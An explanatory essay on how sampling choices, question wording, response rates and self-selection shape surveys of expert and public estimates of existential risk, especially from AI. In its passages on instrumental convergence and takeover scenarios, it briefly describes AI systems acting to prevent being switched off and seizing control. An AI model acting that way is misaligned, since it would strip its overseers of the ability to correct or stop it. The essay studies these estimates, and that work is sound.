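# Narrow and wide sampling in surveys of existential risk

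## What existential risk surveys measure and whom they ask

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the most commonly discussed candidates. Researchers can't calculate the chance of human extinction from past cases, since there are none, so they often ask people to estimate it. They collect a percentage from each person in a group and report the median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size.

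The median depends heavily on the group surveyed. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on such risks, gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In October 2023, AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gave a median of 5% for the same kind of outcome caused by AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, about 1/66 of the summit's figure. Rose Hadshar and the tournament's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, set out its results on AI together.

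The estimates also don't fall steadily as respondents get further from work on the risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled American adults in June 2023 and estimated a median of 15%, three times the AI researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the highest median here, from an audience polled before a public lecture on the dangers of AI.

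| Group | When | Answers | Outcome and deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience at a Harvard book talk, polled by Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded; no deadline | 40–60% band |
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
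| US adults, polled by Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | 2,407 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 15% |
| AI conference authors, surveyed by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no deadline | 5% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, reported by Hadshar | June–October 2022 | 29 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100 | 3% |
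| Superforecasters in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | 88 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100 | 0.38% |

### Different questions, different answers

Of the six results in the last column, only those from the tournament's specialists and superforecasters come from questions with the same wording, asked in the same months. In any other comparison, some of the spread comes from differences between the questions and would remain even if the same people had answered all of them.

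Surveys differ in the outcome they ask about. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Someone who expects AI systems to take over and leave humans alive should give a high probability on the question put to conference authors and a low one on the tournament's. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Philosophers' definitions tend to be wide. Toby Ord's, which Hadshar cites for contrast with the tournament's, is "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Some questions set a much lower bar. The tournament's forecasters also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The AI specialists' median for 2100 was 12%, against 3% for extinction, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%, against 0.38%. Humanity might well recover from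 losing a tenth of its members, so these larger figures are not estimates of existential risk.

Surveys also differ in which causes they cover. The summit's question covered every cause, while most of the other rows cover AI alone. A closer match from the tournament is the all-cause forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. All-cause figures should be higher than AI-only figures, because extinction by AI is one way of going extinct, but this does not always hold between surveys. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies in the United States and China, the American median for extinction from any cause this century was 5%, a third of what Rethink Priorities found for AI alone. One person could not coherently hold both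 views, but these figures come from two different samples of the American public, who answered differently worded questions.

Changing the deadline moves the median the most. The tournament's AI specialists put extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, a 150-fold rise among the same few dozen people. The superforecasters' medians for those dates were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%. The specialists' median was therefore 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. The conference authors' question had no deadline, so they could count a catastrophe in the year 2300. It also covered a wider range of outcomes than the specialists' question, yet the conference authors' median was only two percentage points higher than the specialists' median for 2100. If both groups had answered the same question, the specialists' median might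 have been higher.

Surveys also differ in the conditions they set and the form of answer they allow. Kestin and Soares borrowed their wording from Grace and colleagues but told the audience to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely without outside interference. Anyone who expects governments to step in, and thinks it would help, should give a higher answer under that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a panel's answers from May and June 2026, shows how much an assumption can matter. The median expert put the chance of AI killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Kestin and Soares also asked their audience to choose from seven bands, whereas the conference authors typed a number. The lowest band was "under 5%", so the tournament's two groups would both have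 fallen in it, even though their estimates were eightfold apart.

Differences in date are harder to allow for. AI advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2026, but that may not explain the high figures of 2026. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It did not change between 2022 and 2023 even though researchers' forecast for when such machines would become feasible moved 13 years closer. The 2026 panel's 10%, which already assumes rapid progress, is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's specialists gave in 2022 for nearly the same event. Because these were different specialists, we can't tell whether the lower figure reflects a change in opinion or a difference in who was asked.

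Who answers does make a difference, because the eightfold gap between specialists and superforecasters remains in the tournament, where outcome, cause, deadline and date were fixed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially moved the other.

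### From the population to the published number

The target population is the group whose views a survey is meant to describe. For Rethink Priorities, it was all adults in the United States. Researchers can rarely invite a whole population, so they draw invitations from a list called the sampling frame. Rethink Priorities used Prolific, an online pool of people who take surveys, and adjusted the results to match the country's mix of age, income, education, party and so on. Roughly 7% of American adults never use the internet, and no adjustment can recover what they would have said. Grace and colleagues wanted the views of AI researchers, and their frame was people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues. On most readings of "AI researcher", the population also includes engineers who build AI systems at companies and publish nothing, but this frame excludes them.

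The response rate is the share of invited people who take part. Grace and colleagues had a response rate of 15% among the conference authors they invited. Survey researchers call the other 85% unit non-response, meaning that they did not take the survey at all. At the Harvard talk, 129 of about 180 people in the room (about 72%) completed the first questionnaire, but the published comparison uses only the 89 who also completed the one afterwards. A low response rate distorts a result only if the people who did not take part would have answered differently from those who did.

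Item non-response is a narrower category, in which someone takes the survey but skips a question or stops before reaching it. It was low among the conference authors, of whom 95% finished, and over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. The table shows only 1,321 answers from 2,778 participants mainly because each participant received one of three versions of the extinction question. The three versions together drew 2,637 answers. The summit's figure of 59 counts only the respondents who agreed to have their answers made public.

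The last choice is which single number should represent the group. Suppose five people answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean (the sum divided by the number of people) is 19.4%, and most of that comes from one person. Real answers about extinction are similarly lopsided. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses the 1,321 conference authors' answers and reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Among American adults, Rethink Priorities estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, while the most common answer was about 1% and about 13% of people would choose exactly zero. Both 26% and 1% are therefore defensible summaries of the same poll. The choice also affects comparisons between groups, since the public's median is three times the conference authors'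 but its mean is only 1.6 times theirs. The table uses medians throughout because they are the safer guide to what a typical member thinks, but a median of 5% is compatible with a large minority being very worried. Between 41% and 51% of the conference authors, depending on the version of the question, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

### Describing a group and estimating the risk

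People use these numbers to describe what a group believes. A legislator, for example, may want to know whether AI researchers as a profession are worried. People also use them as evidence about how large the risk is, which matters when deciding how much to spend on preventing it. Much confusion comes from treating a group's belief as the size of the risk, usually when a writer moves from "the median researcher says 5%" to "there is a 5% chance".

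The two uses have different standards of success. Let *s* be the median in the sample, *m* the median that the whole target population would give to the same question, and *p* the probability that the best available evidence would support. Then

*s* − *p* = (*s* − *m*) + (*m* − *p*).

The difference *s* − *m* is the error in describing the group. Better sampling frames and higher response rates reduce it, and a complete census would in principle remove it. The difference *m* − *p* is the group's own error about the world, which better sampling cannot reduce. Only *s* − *m* matters when a survey is used to describe the group, but when it is used as evidence about the risk, the total error matters, and the two parts can cancel. For example, a profession's true median might be 5% (*m*), while a survey that over-represents its worried members finds 8% (*s*) and the evidence supports 10% (*p*).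 The survey overstates the profession's median by three points, but it is only two points below the figure the evidence supports, while a perfect census would be five points below it.

A sample can be suitable for describing a group's opinions but not for estimating the risk itself, or the other way round. The poll of American adults describes reasonably well how Americans answer questions about AI and extinction, but it would take a further argument to show that most of them know anything relevant. The tournament is closer to the reverse. Its organisers cautioned that the specialists who signed up did not represent their fields, and there is little need to poll superforecasters just to learn what superforecasters think. They are worth asking because they may be right, though Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on what skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. Grace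 and colleagues likewise say that their own respondents' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", though they count them as one piece of the puzzle.

The Harvard lecture shows the difference between describing an audience's opinion and estimating the risk. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band before the lecture and in the 60–80% band about an hour later, when 29 of the 89 had raised their answer and 6 had lowered theirs. Both medians can correctly describe what the audience thought at the time, but they conflict as estimates of the risk, because the danger from AI did not grow during the talk. The poll results don't show whether the audience had learned something, which could make the later figure better, or had heard mainly from one side or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

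### The two worries

A narrow sample consists of people chosen because they work on the risk in question or follow it closely, like the summit's attendees. Such samples are prone to self-selection, meaning that people's own choices determine who ends up in them. People who already think a risk is large are more likely to make a career of working on it, and may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. Those who looked into it and found little to fear have mostly moved on to other work, so they aren't surveyed. A high median estimate may therefore reflect who enters the field more than what people learn there.

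A wide sample draws on a whole profession or the general public, whether or not its members have thought about the risk. Some of their answers may be non-attitudes, made up on the spot by people who had no view before being asked. In the data, these look the same as answers based on ten years' study. If many answers are non-attitudes, small changes in the question's wording or format may shift the median a lot, which is called a framing effect. Rethink Priorities raised a related doubt about its own poll, noting that people who answer in percentages may not have a good understanding of what the different percentages imply.

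## The case for asking people who study the risk

Researchers who survey narrow samples usually know about self-selection. They accept it because they doubt that most other people have a view worth recording. Their argument runs like this:

1. Whether something will destroy or permanently cripple humanity is an unusual question, and no ordinary profession trains people to answer it.
2. Skill in building a technology is not skill in judging its long-run dangers.
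3. People who haven't worked through the arguments about a risk can give a number, but they have no considered view for the number to express.

So a survey meant to collect considered views should go to people who have worked through the arguments.

To estimate the chance that AI causes extinction, someone has to judge whether developers will build systems far more capable than people, whether those systems will pursue aims nobody intended, whether people will notice in time to correct them, and whether the damage would be permanent. A degree in machine learning helps mainly with the first of these judgments. Economics and military history bear on some of the others, but few economists or historians have a reason to combine all four into one estimate. People who work on existential risk do. However, a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and nobody gets that kind of correction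 about extinction. There are therefore grounds for doubting estimates from other professions, but this doesn't show that specialists in the risk are any good at estimating it.

For the second premise, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers mostly specialise in one branch of their subject, and that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. How far this holds depends on the danger. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb's designers were the right people to ask because the question could be answered with physics they already used, but that physics was much less help in judging whether the bomb would lead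 to a nuclear war.

AI probably poses questions of both kinds. Field borrows a distinction from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach, which reasons from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced ones. Someone who trusts the engineering approach will think that builders know more about the long-run danger than the second premise allows.

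### How many AI researchers know the arguments

The third premise is partly a factual claim, and Field tested it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated how well they knew four terms from general machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

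One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. A system built to cure a disease and one built to make money would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that. The idea is central to many arguments about AI takeover because it explains how a system could become dangerous without anyone giving it a hostile aim.

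Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% of all respondents and 70% of academics had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The share who had heard of the term at all must be higher than the 21% given in Field's abstract, since about 16% more knew a little about it.) More respondents knew the broader phrase "AI alignment problem", meaning the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people value, but a third had at most heard of it. Familiarity in the whole profession may have been lower still because, as Field acknowledges, researchers interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

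Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements, not to estimate a probability of extinction. One statement was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. People who knew instrumental convergence better tended to disagree with that statement, but the correlation was only −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The strongest correlation that Field reports between knowing a safety term and these beliefs about risk was −0.30, for the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with variation in the other, about 5% in the first case and 9% in the second. Field calls the relationship strong and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but I would call the relationship weak based on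 these percentages.

A few people may account for much of the correlations. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They knew the safety terms best, and their average agreement with the "overstated" statement was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. Field reports the correlations only for the whole sample, so readers can't tell how strong they would be without this group.

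Knowing a term is also an imperfect test of knowing the idea. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew the term.

A sceptic could find support in the same data. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised statistical tool, were more likely to agree that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Knowledge of instrumental convergence had no statistically significant correlation with agreement. Some people might therefore be worried because they know little about machine learning, just as others might be sceptical because they know little about safety research.

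Field's survey is good evidence that many AI researchers haven't seen the arguments in the form specialists use. It is much weaker evidence that they would agree with the specialists if they had. Field gave respondents a short passage to read, and it had no clear effect on their opinions.

### Four surveys of people who work on existential risk

The four surveys below all relied to some degree on people who study the risk. They recruited respondents through a conference, through research organisations or from a guest list.

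| Respondents | Invited | Replies | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at an Oxford conference, July 2008 | Not reported | Not reported | Human extinction from any cause before 2100 | 19% | Not reported |
| AI safety and governance researchers, August 2020 | 135 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI; no deadline | 10% | 23% |
| Researchers on long-term AI topics, May 2021 | About 117 | 44 | The future is drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended; no deadline | 30% | 40% |
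| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Not reported | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The oldest of these surveys, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), was an informal poll at a conference on global catastrophic risks. It asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimates for extinction were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 4% from war, 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. The answers look considered in at least one respect, since respondents separated the chance of a disaster from the chance that it would kill everyone. They thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but only a hundredth as likely to cause extinction.

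The poll has obvious weaknesses. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, and they note that some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the published medians too high. They also warn of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge something more likely after seeing it split into named parts. The sample was also only loosely narrow. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that hosted the conference, billed it as a gathering of experts on a range of catastrophic risks. A participant who had spent a career on one danger could therefore give estimates for all the others, although the argument from considered judgment supports listening to that person only about the danger they had studied.

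For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 56% replied, compared with 15% of the conference authors whom Grace and colleagues invited. They mainly asked how an existential catastrophe from AI would come about if one occurred. Respondents gave probabilities for five scenarios and for "other", and the instructions told them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. An hour is a low bar, but the rule selects people who have thought about a scenario, whatever they concluded.

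These researchers still disagreed after thinking about the scenarios. The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the best-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI system rapidly takes over the world. Clarke and colleagues caution that they may have done so because they had come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. Still, the change suggests that people in the field don't simply hold on to the belief that brought them there.

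The same researchers gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, and remarks that even people who work on the problem mostly consider catastrophe unlikely. The conference authors answered a differently worded question, but 10% is not dramatically higher than their 5%, so narrow samples don't always give alarming medians.

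### Two similar surveys with different results

Nine months later, Rob Bensinger ran a survey that did give high figures. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff are among the most pessimistic about AI. He sent the survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, including some who had recently left OpenAI, and 44 of them (38%) replied. He first asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The second question, shown in the table, was the same except that the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Its median answer was 30%.

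The results puzzled readers. One, who kept a database of published estimates, found that the new figures were about the fourth highest of 15 or so, even though many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. One possible explanation was that people give lower numbers in public than they do anonymously, to avoid sounding like cranks. But the same reader pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures. One of the researchers behind the August 2020 survey then posted its overall result, a median of 10%.

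That made the puzzle worse, because the 2020 question also covered catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI, so it should have drawn higher answers. On a literal reading, it even included a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time. Clarke and colleagues said in reply to a reader that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that they should have made this clear to respondents.

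Part of the difference came from who was invited. Of the 27 people in Bensinger's survey who named an employer, five worked at MIRI, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%. Without those five, the mean for the whole survey would fall from 40% to about 35%. In the 2020 survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. A higher response rate among MIRI staff doesn't seem to be the cause, since they were about 15% of the people Bensinger invited and 19% of those who replied and named an employer. Inviting everyone on one small research team was enough to move the result by several percentage points.

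MIRI employees' answers don't explain the whole difference. Among respondents who named another employer, the mean was 28%, fairly close to the 23% in the 2020 survey, but the median was 26%, still more than double the 2020 median. The answer format may have contributed. Bensinger let people type any probability, whereas the 2020 survey gave them a list of options, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. As Bensinger observed, such a list suggests to respondents that low answers are normal.

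Chance also affects the result when so few people answer. If 44 respondents were a random sample from a large group, the group's median could plausibly lie anywhere between the 16th and 29th of their answers, ranked from lowest to highest. In this survey one person answered 2% and another 96%, so that interval could cover a wide range of probabilities.

Bensinger gave other reasons for caution. People's views may have affected whether they replied. The survey grew out of a public argument on an internet forum, which may have influenced respondents who were following it. Respondents may also have known that the person asking thought the risk was high. Many said their numbers were unstable or might change with more thought. Some also found the outcome ambiguous, so respondents didn't all answer the same question. One couldn't tell whether "drastically less" valuable meant a ruined world or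 a wonderful one that fell far short of its potential, and gave an answer in between.

In 2017, Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a claim close to the first question more than a 10% chance. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) from those organisations who did safety or strategy research gave more than 10%. Opinion may have shifted in the meantime, but the inaccurate prediction is a reason to survey specialists instead of relying on one insider's impression of their views.

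### The summit and the national security survey

The 2026 summit was invitation-only, which makes its sample the narrowest of the four. Half of its respondents gave answers between 14% and 50%, nine of the 59 gave 70% or more, and nobody gave less than 5%. The conference authors' median of 5% would have been at the bottom of the summit's range. Attendees may have become convinced over years of studying the subject that the risk can't be tiny, or self-selection may have kept out anyone who thought it was.

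The organisers say that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve attention. One critic argued that the guest list favoured a cluster of opinion that represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, which would mean that the summit does not represent even specialists in existential risk. Attendees could also read memos by prominent members of the community beforehand, though the organiser who replied thought that many had completed the survey before reading them.

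National security practitioners and experts are a useful comparison because they have relevant experience but didn't choose their careers out of concern about extinction. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, invited 350 of them in the United States, and 111 completed the survey between April and July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Most respondents put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

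About a quarter of the respondents (26%) saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Their median probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. (A web summary by the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, gives this as 33% of respondents expecting a loss of control, which is a different claim.) The group apparently thought that people could well lose control of AI but would almost certainly survive. However, a respondent might have counted a single escaped system as AI outside human control, which would be a far smaller event than the permanent disempowerment in the summit's question.

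The gap between the summit's 25% and the practitioners' figure of under 1% is a poor measure of how much the choice of respondents matters, because the summit's question covered more outcomes and causes and had a later deadline. The practitioners were also not a representative sample of their profession. The institute recruited them through its own networks and other participants' suggestions, and 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that the sample may over-represent people who see AI as an important issue. If so, the low extinction figure is more striking, because it came from people who take AI seriously as a danger.

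A defender of narrow samples could fairly reply that a career in cybersecurity or arms control is not the same as studying extinction. But self-selection is likely to get worse as a survey requires more years of study. The argument from considered judgment requires only that respondents have worked through the case for the risk, so it also supports asking people who found that case unconvincing and left the field. Similar sorting may happen among forecasters. A commenter in the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* suggests that those who come to think the risk is substantial may leave forecasting to work on AI safety.

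Field's design avoids some of this because it starts from a broad list and then measures what each respondent knows. With a larger sample and a question about extinction, researchers could select the well-informed respondents afterwards, regardless of their conclusions.

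## How self-selection changes a survey's result

People select themselves into or out of a survey when they choose a field of work, when they make other choices that affect whether they are invited, and when they decide whether to reply. Their beliefs about a risk can affect each of these choices, which can raise or lower the survey's result.

Even a perfect census of people who work on existential risk would reflect who chose that work. In the earlier notation, who enters the field affects *m*, the population's true median, while who is listed and who replies affect *s* − *m*, the error in describing that population.

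### Entering a field

People who think AI could destroy humanity have a reason to work on AI safety, and more reason than others to leave capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. Suppose 100 graduates are equally well informed, and 20 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 30% while the other 80 put it at 2%. Half of the worried graduates and one in twenty of the others go into safety. The safety field then has 10 worried members and 4 unworried ones, so its median estimate is 30%. The median among the 86 who went elsewhere is 2%. The two groups seem to disagree sharply, although they are equally well informed.

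Selection can also remove worried people from a group. If worried forecasters leave for safety work, as the commenter quoted earlier suggested, the median risk estimate among the remaining forecasters falls. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain may see no point in trying to prevent it, which would remove the highest estimates from the safety field. In capabilities research, it is hard to predict whether selection raises or lowers estimates. People who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to enter the field, and they have more to fear from AI than people who expect it to stay weak. But those who also expect it to be dangerous may not want to build it.

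A job can also change someone's beliefs after they take it. Safety researchers' careers depend on other people taking the risk seriously, while AI developers want the public to see their products as useful rather than as a threat to humanity. Researchers can't tell this motivated reasoning from selection in a one-off survey. To separate the two, they would have to ask students for their estimates before the students chose a career, then follow them for years. None of the surveys described so far did this. Clarke and colleagues asked safety and governance researchers how their views had changed since their first year in the field, but they couldn't ask people who had already left.

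### Getting onto the list

Researchers draw up the list of invitees, but whether people qualify for it depends largely on their own choices. Someone is on a list of conference authors because they chose to publish at that conference, and on a list of safety researchers because they took a job at a certain organisation. A list of conference authors may miss safety researchers who publish mostly online, which would lower the survey's median risk estimate.

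Volunteering can have a similar effect. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI one of the most serious problems. Specialists in that movement were probably more likely to hear about the tournament and spend months on it. If so, the specialists' median may be higher than their professions' median, although attending a meetup doesn't prove that someone holds a particular view.

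Even a sensible rule for choosing whom to listen to can select people by their conclusions. In one online discussion of AI risk estimates, a participant paid attention mainly to people who had shown they could reason seriously about strange futures, and couldn't name any who put the risk below about 10%. Another participant compared this to tax policy, where someone who thinks other problems matter more will never write about tax and so will never show that they can reason about it. Similarly, a list of people who have written seriously about existential risk will leave out capable people who think the risk is small or that nobody can do much about it.

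### Deciding whether to reply

Survey researchers have studied people's decisions to reply much more closely than their career choices, because they can run experiments on replies. Their main account of how a survey's subject affects these decisions is leverage-saliency theory. In this theory, each feature of an invitation, such as the survey's topic, sponsor, length or payment, has a leverage and a saliency. Leverage is how much the feature matters to a particular person, and whether it makes them more or less likely to reply. Saliency is how prominent the invitation makes the feature. A topic that someone cares about deeply will have little effect if the invitation doesn't mention it, and a payment can bring in people who have no interest in the topic.

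Robert Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko tested the theory in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004). They sampled five populations with known connections to certain topics, and varied the survey's topic and the payment. They predicted that people interested in the topic would cooperate more often, that payment would narrow this difference, and that the difference would distort some of the survey's results. Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß report in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) that the first prediction held up, and they list several other studies with similar findings.

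One of the largest effects of topic interest on response rates comes from a study of bowlers at a tournament. In *The Impact of Topic Interest on Mail Survey Response Behaviour* (1994), Martin told some of the bowlers that his questionnaire was about bowling and others that it was about restaurants. Those who got the bowling version were almost twice as likely to reply. Few groups can have a clearer interest in a topic than tournament bowlers have in bowling, so a factor of two is probably near the top of the range for most surveys.

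*The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, 2009) describes a later experiment by Groves and other colleagues on whether interest in a survey's topic also changes the results. The researchers wrote to members of a birdwatching association, donors to the World Wildlife Fund and members of the public. They told some people that the survey was about birds and others that it was about the design of indoor shopping malls. Donors who answered the bird version were much more likely to report having watched birds in the past year than donors who answered the mall version. Enclosing two dollars reduced the difference. However, this was the only one of several such experiments in which the topic had a significant effect. The bird questionnaire also had a large picture of a bird on its cover, which may have reminded people of birdwatching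 they would otherwise have forgotten to report.

Other studies have found small effects or none. *Effects of topic distribution and topic importance on interest and follow-up response* (Lipps and Pollien, 2019) cites reviews of 31 and 68 web surveys in which the correlations between topic interest and response rate were 0.18 and 0.19. Topic interest therefore explained about 3% and 4% of the variation in response rate. But these correlations compare whole surveys, so they don't show how much more often an interested person replies than an uninterested one.

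Tourangeau and colleagues' own experiment is more useful here because they knew the opinions of the people who didn't reply. They surveyed 3,000 members of two online panels about guns, politics and other matters, and invited them all to an apparently unrelated survey a month later. The response rate was 67.0% when the invitation gave the topic as gun control and 67.8% when it gave the topic as crime prevention. People who considered the stated topic important were no more likely to take part. In the first survey, 60% of those who later replied had favoured gun control over gun rights, compared with 61% of those who didn't reply. Belonging to at least five survey panels had a much larger effect on whether someone replied.

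This is good evidence that a controversial topic need not distort who answers. But the participants were habitual survey-takers who expected some reward, and the researchers had already sent about 47,000 invitations to find the original 3,000. AI researchers who get an unexpected email may be choosier about which surveys they answer. The experiment also showed that a survey's stated topic can change the answers, since respondents expressed slightly more support for gun control if they thought the survey was about crime prevention. Announcing that a survey is about human extinction could similarly raise the same people's estimates of the risk, and a reader might mistake the increase for an effect of self-selection.

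Lipps and Pollien also found no effect in their own study. They gave Swiss residents one of six questionnaires, each with a different mix of questions on work, family, politics, religion and other subjects. Of the 2,091 who replied, 79% also completed a second questionnaire. Those who had been asked more questions about subjects important to them were no more likely to complete the second one. The invitation to it didn't mention any topic, so leverage-saliency theory would predict little effect.

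A topic can also put people off. Gummer and colleagues cite an experiment in which more people replied when the invitation didn't reveal that the survey was about politics. An invitation that mentions existential risk might therefore put off researchers who find the subject silly and attract those who worry about it. It might also attract confident sceptics who want their view recorded.

Self-selection probably adds less bias in narrow samples than in wide ones. Nearly everyone who works on existential risk is interested in it, so interest can't differ much between those who reply and those who don't. Most of the selection in a narrow sample happens before the invitations go out.

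### How large the error is

Let *r* be a person's response propensity, the probability that they reply if invited, and let *y* be the answer they would give. The mean answer among respondents differs from the mean among everyone invited by approximately

bias ≈ Cov(*r*, *y*) / *r̄*,

where *r̄* is the average response propensity. Cov(*r*, *y*), the covariance, measures how far propensities and answers rise and fall together. To calculate it, take each person's distance from the average propensity, multiply it by their distance from the average answer, and average the results over everyone invited.

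Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would put the risk at 20% and 800 would put it at 1%, so the true mean is 4.8%. The worried researchers reply at a rate of 30% and the others at 10%, so the average response propensity is 14%.

- Each worried researcher is 0.16 above the average propensity and 15.2 percentage points above the average answer, which gives a product of 2.432.
- Each of the others is 0.04 below the average propensity and 3.8 points below the average answer, which gives a product of 0.152.
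- The covariance is 0.2 × 2.432 + 0.8 × 0.152 = 0.608.
- The bias is 0.608 / 0.14, or about 4.3 points.

The respondents' mean should therefore be about 9.1%, nearly double the true mean. Counting the replies gives the same figure, since the survey gets 60 answers of 20% and 80 answers of 1%.

The median is 1% both among the respondents and among everyone invited, because the unworried researchers are still a majority of those who reply. This is another reason to prefer medians when selection is a concern. But if the worried researchers replied more than four times as often as the others, they would become the majority and the median would jump from 1% to 20%. Real answers are more spread out, so a real median would shift gradually.

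The formula also shows why a low response rate does not by itself make a survey biased. If the two groups replied at 60% and 20%, the response rate would double to 28%, but the respondents' mean would still be 9.1%. If both replied at 5%, there would be no bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a review of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the rate of non-response and the bias. It also describes a comparison of two American polls with response rates of 25% and 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 measures and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

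Why people don't reply to a survey matters more than how many don't. Political scientists have argued about this in American polling. Cavari and Freedman found that as response rates fell, samples contained too many politically engaged people, whose views were more polarised. Mellon and Prosser countered that the effect depends on whether pollsters fail to reach people or people refuse to cooperate. A spam filter that stops half of a survey's invitations at random lowers everyone's chance of replying by the same proportion, so the bias doesn't change. The bias grows if people read the invitation and delete it because they think AI risk is nonsense.

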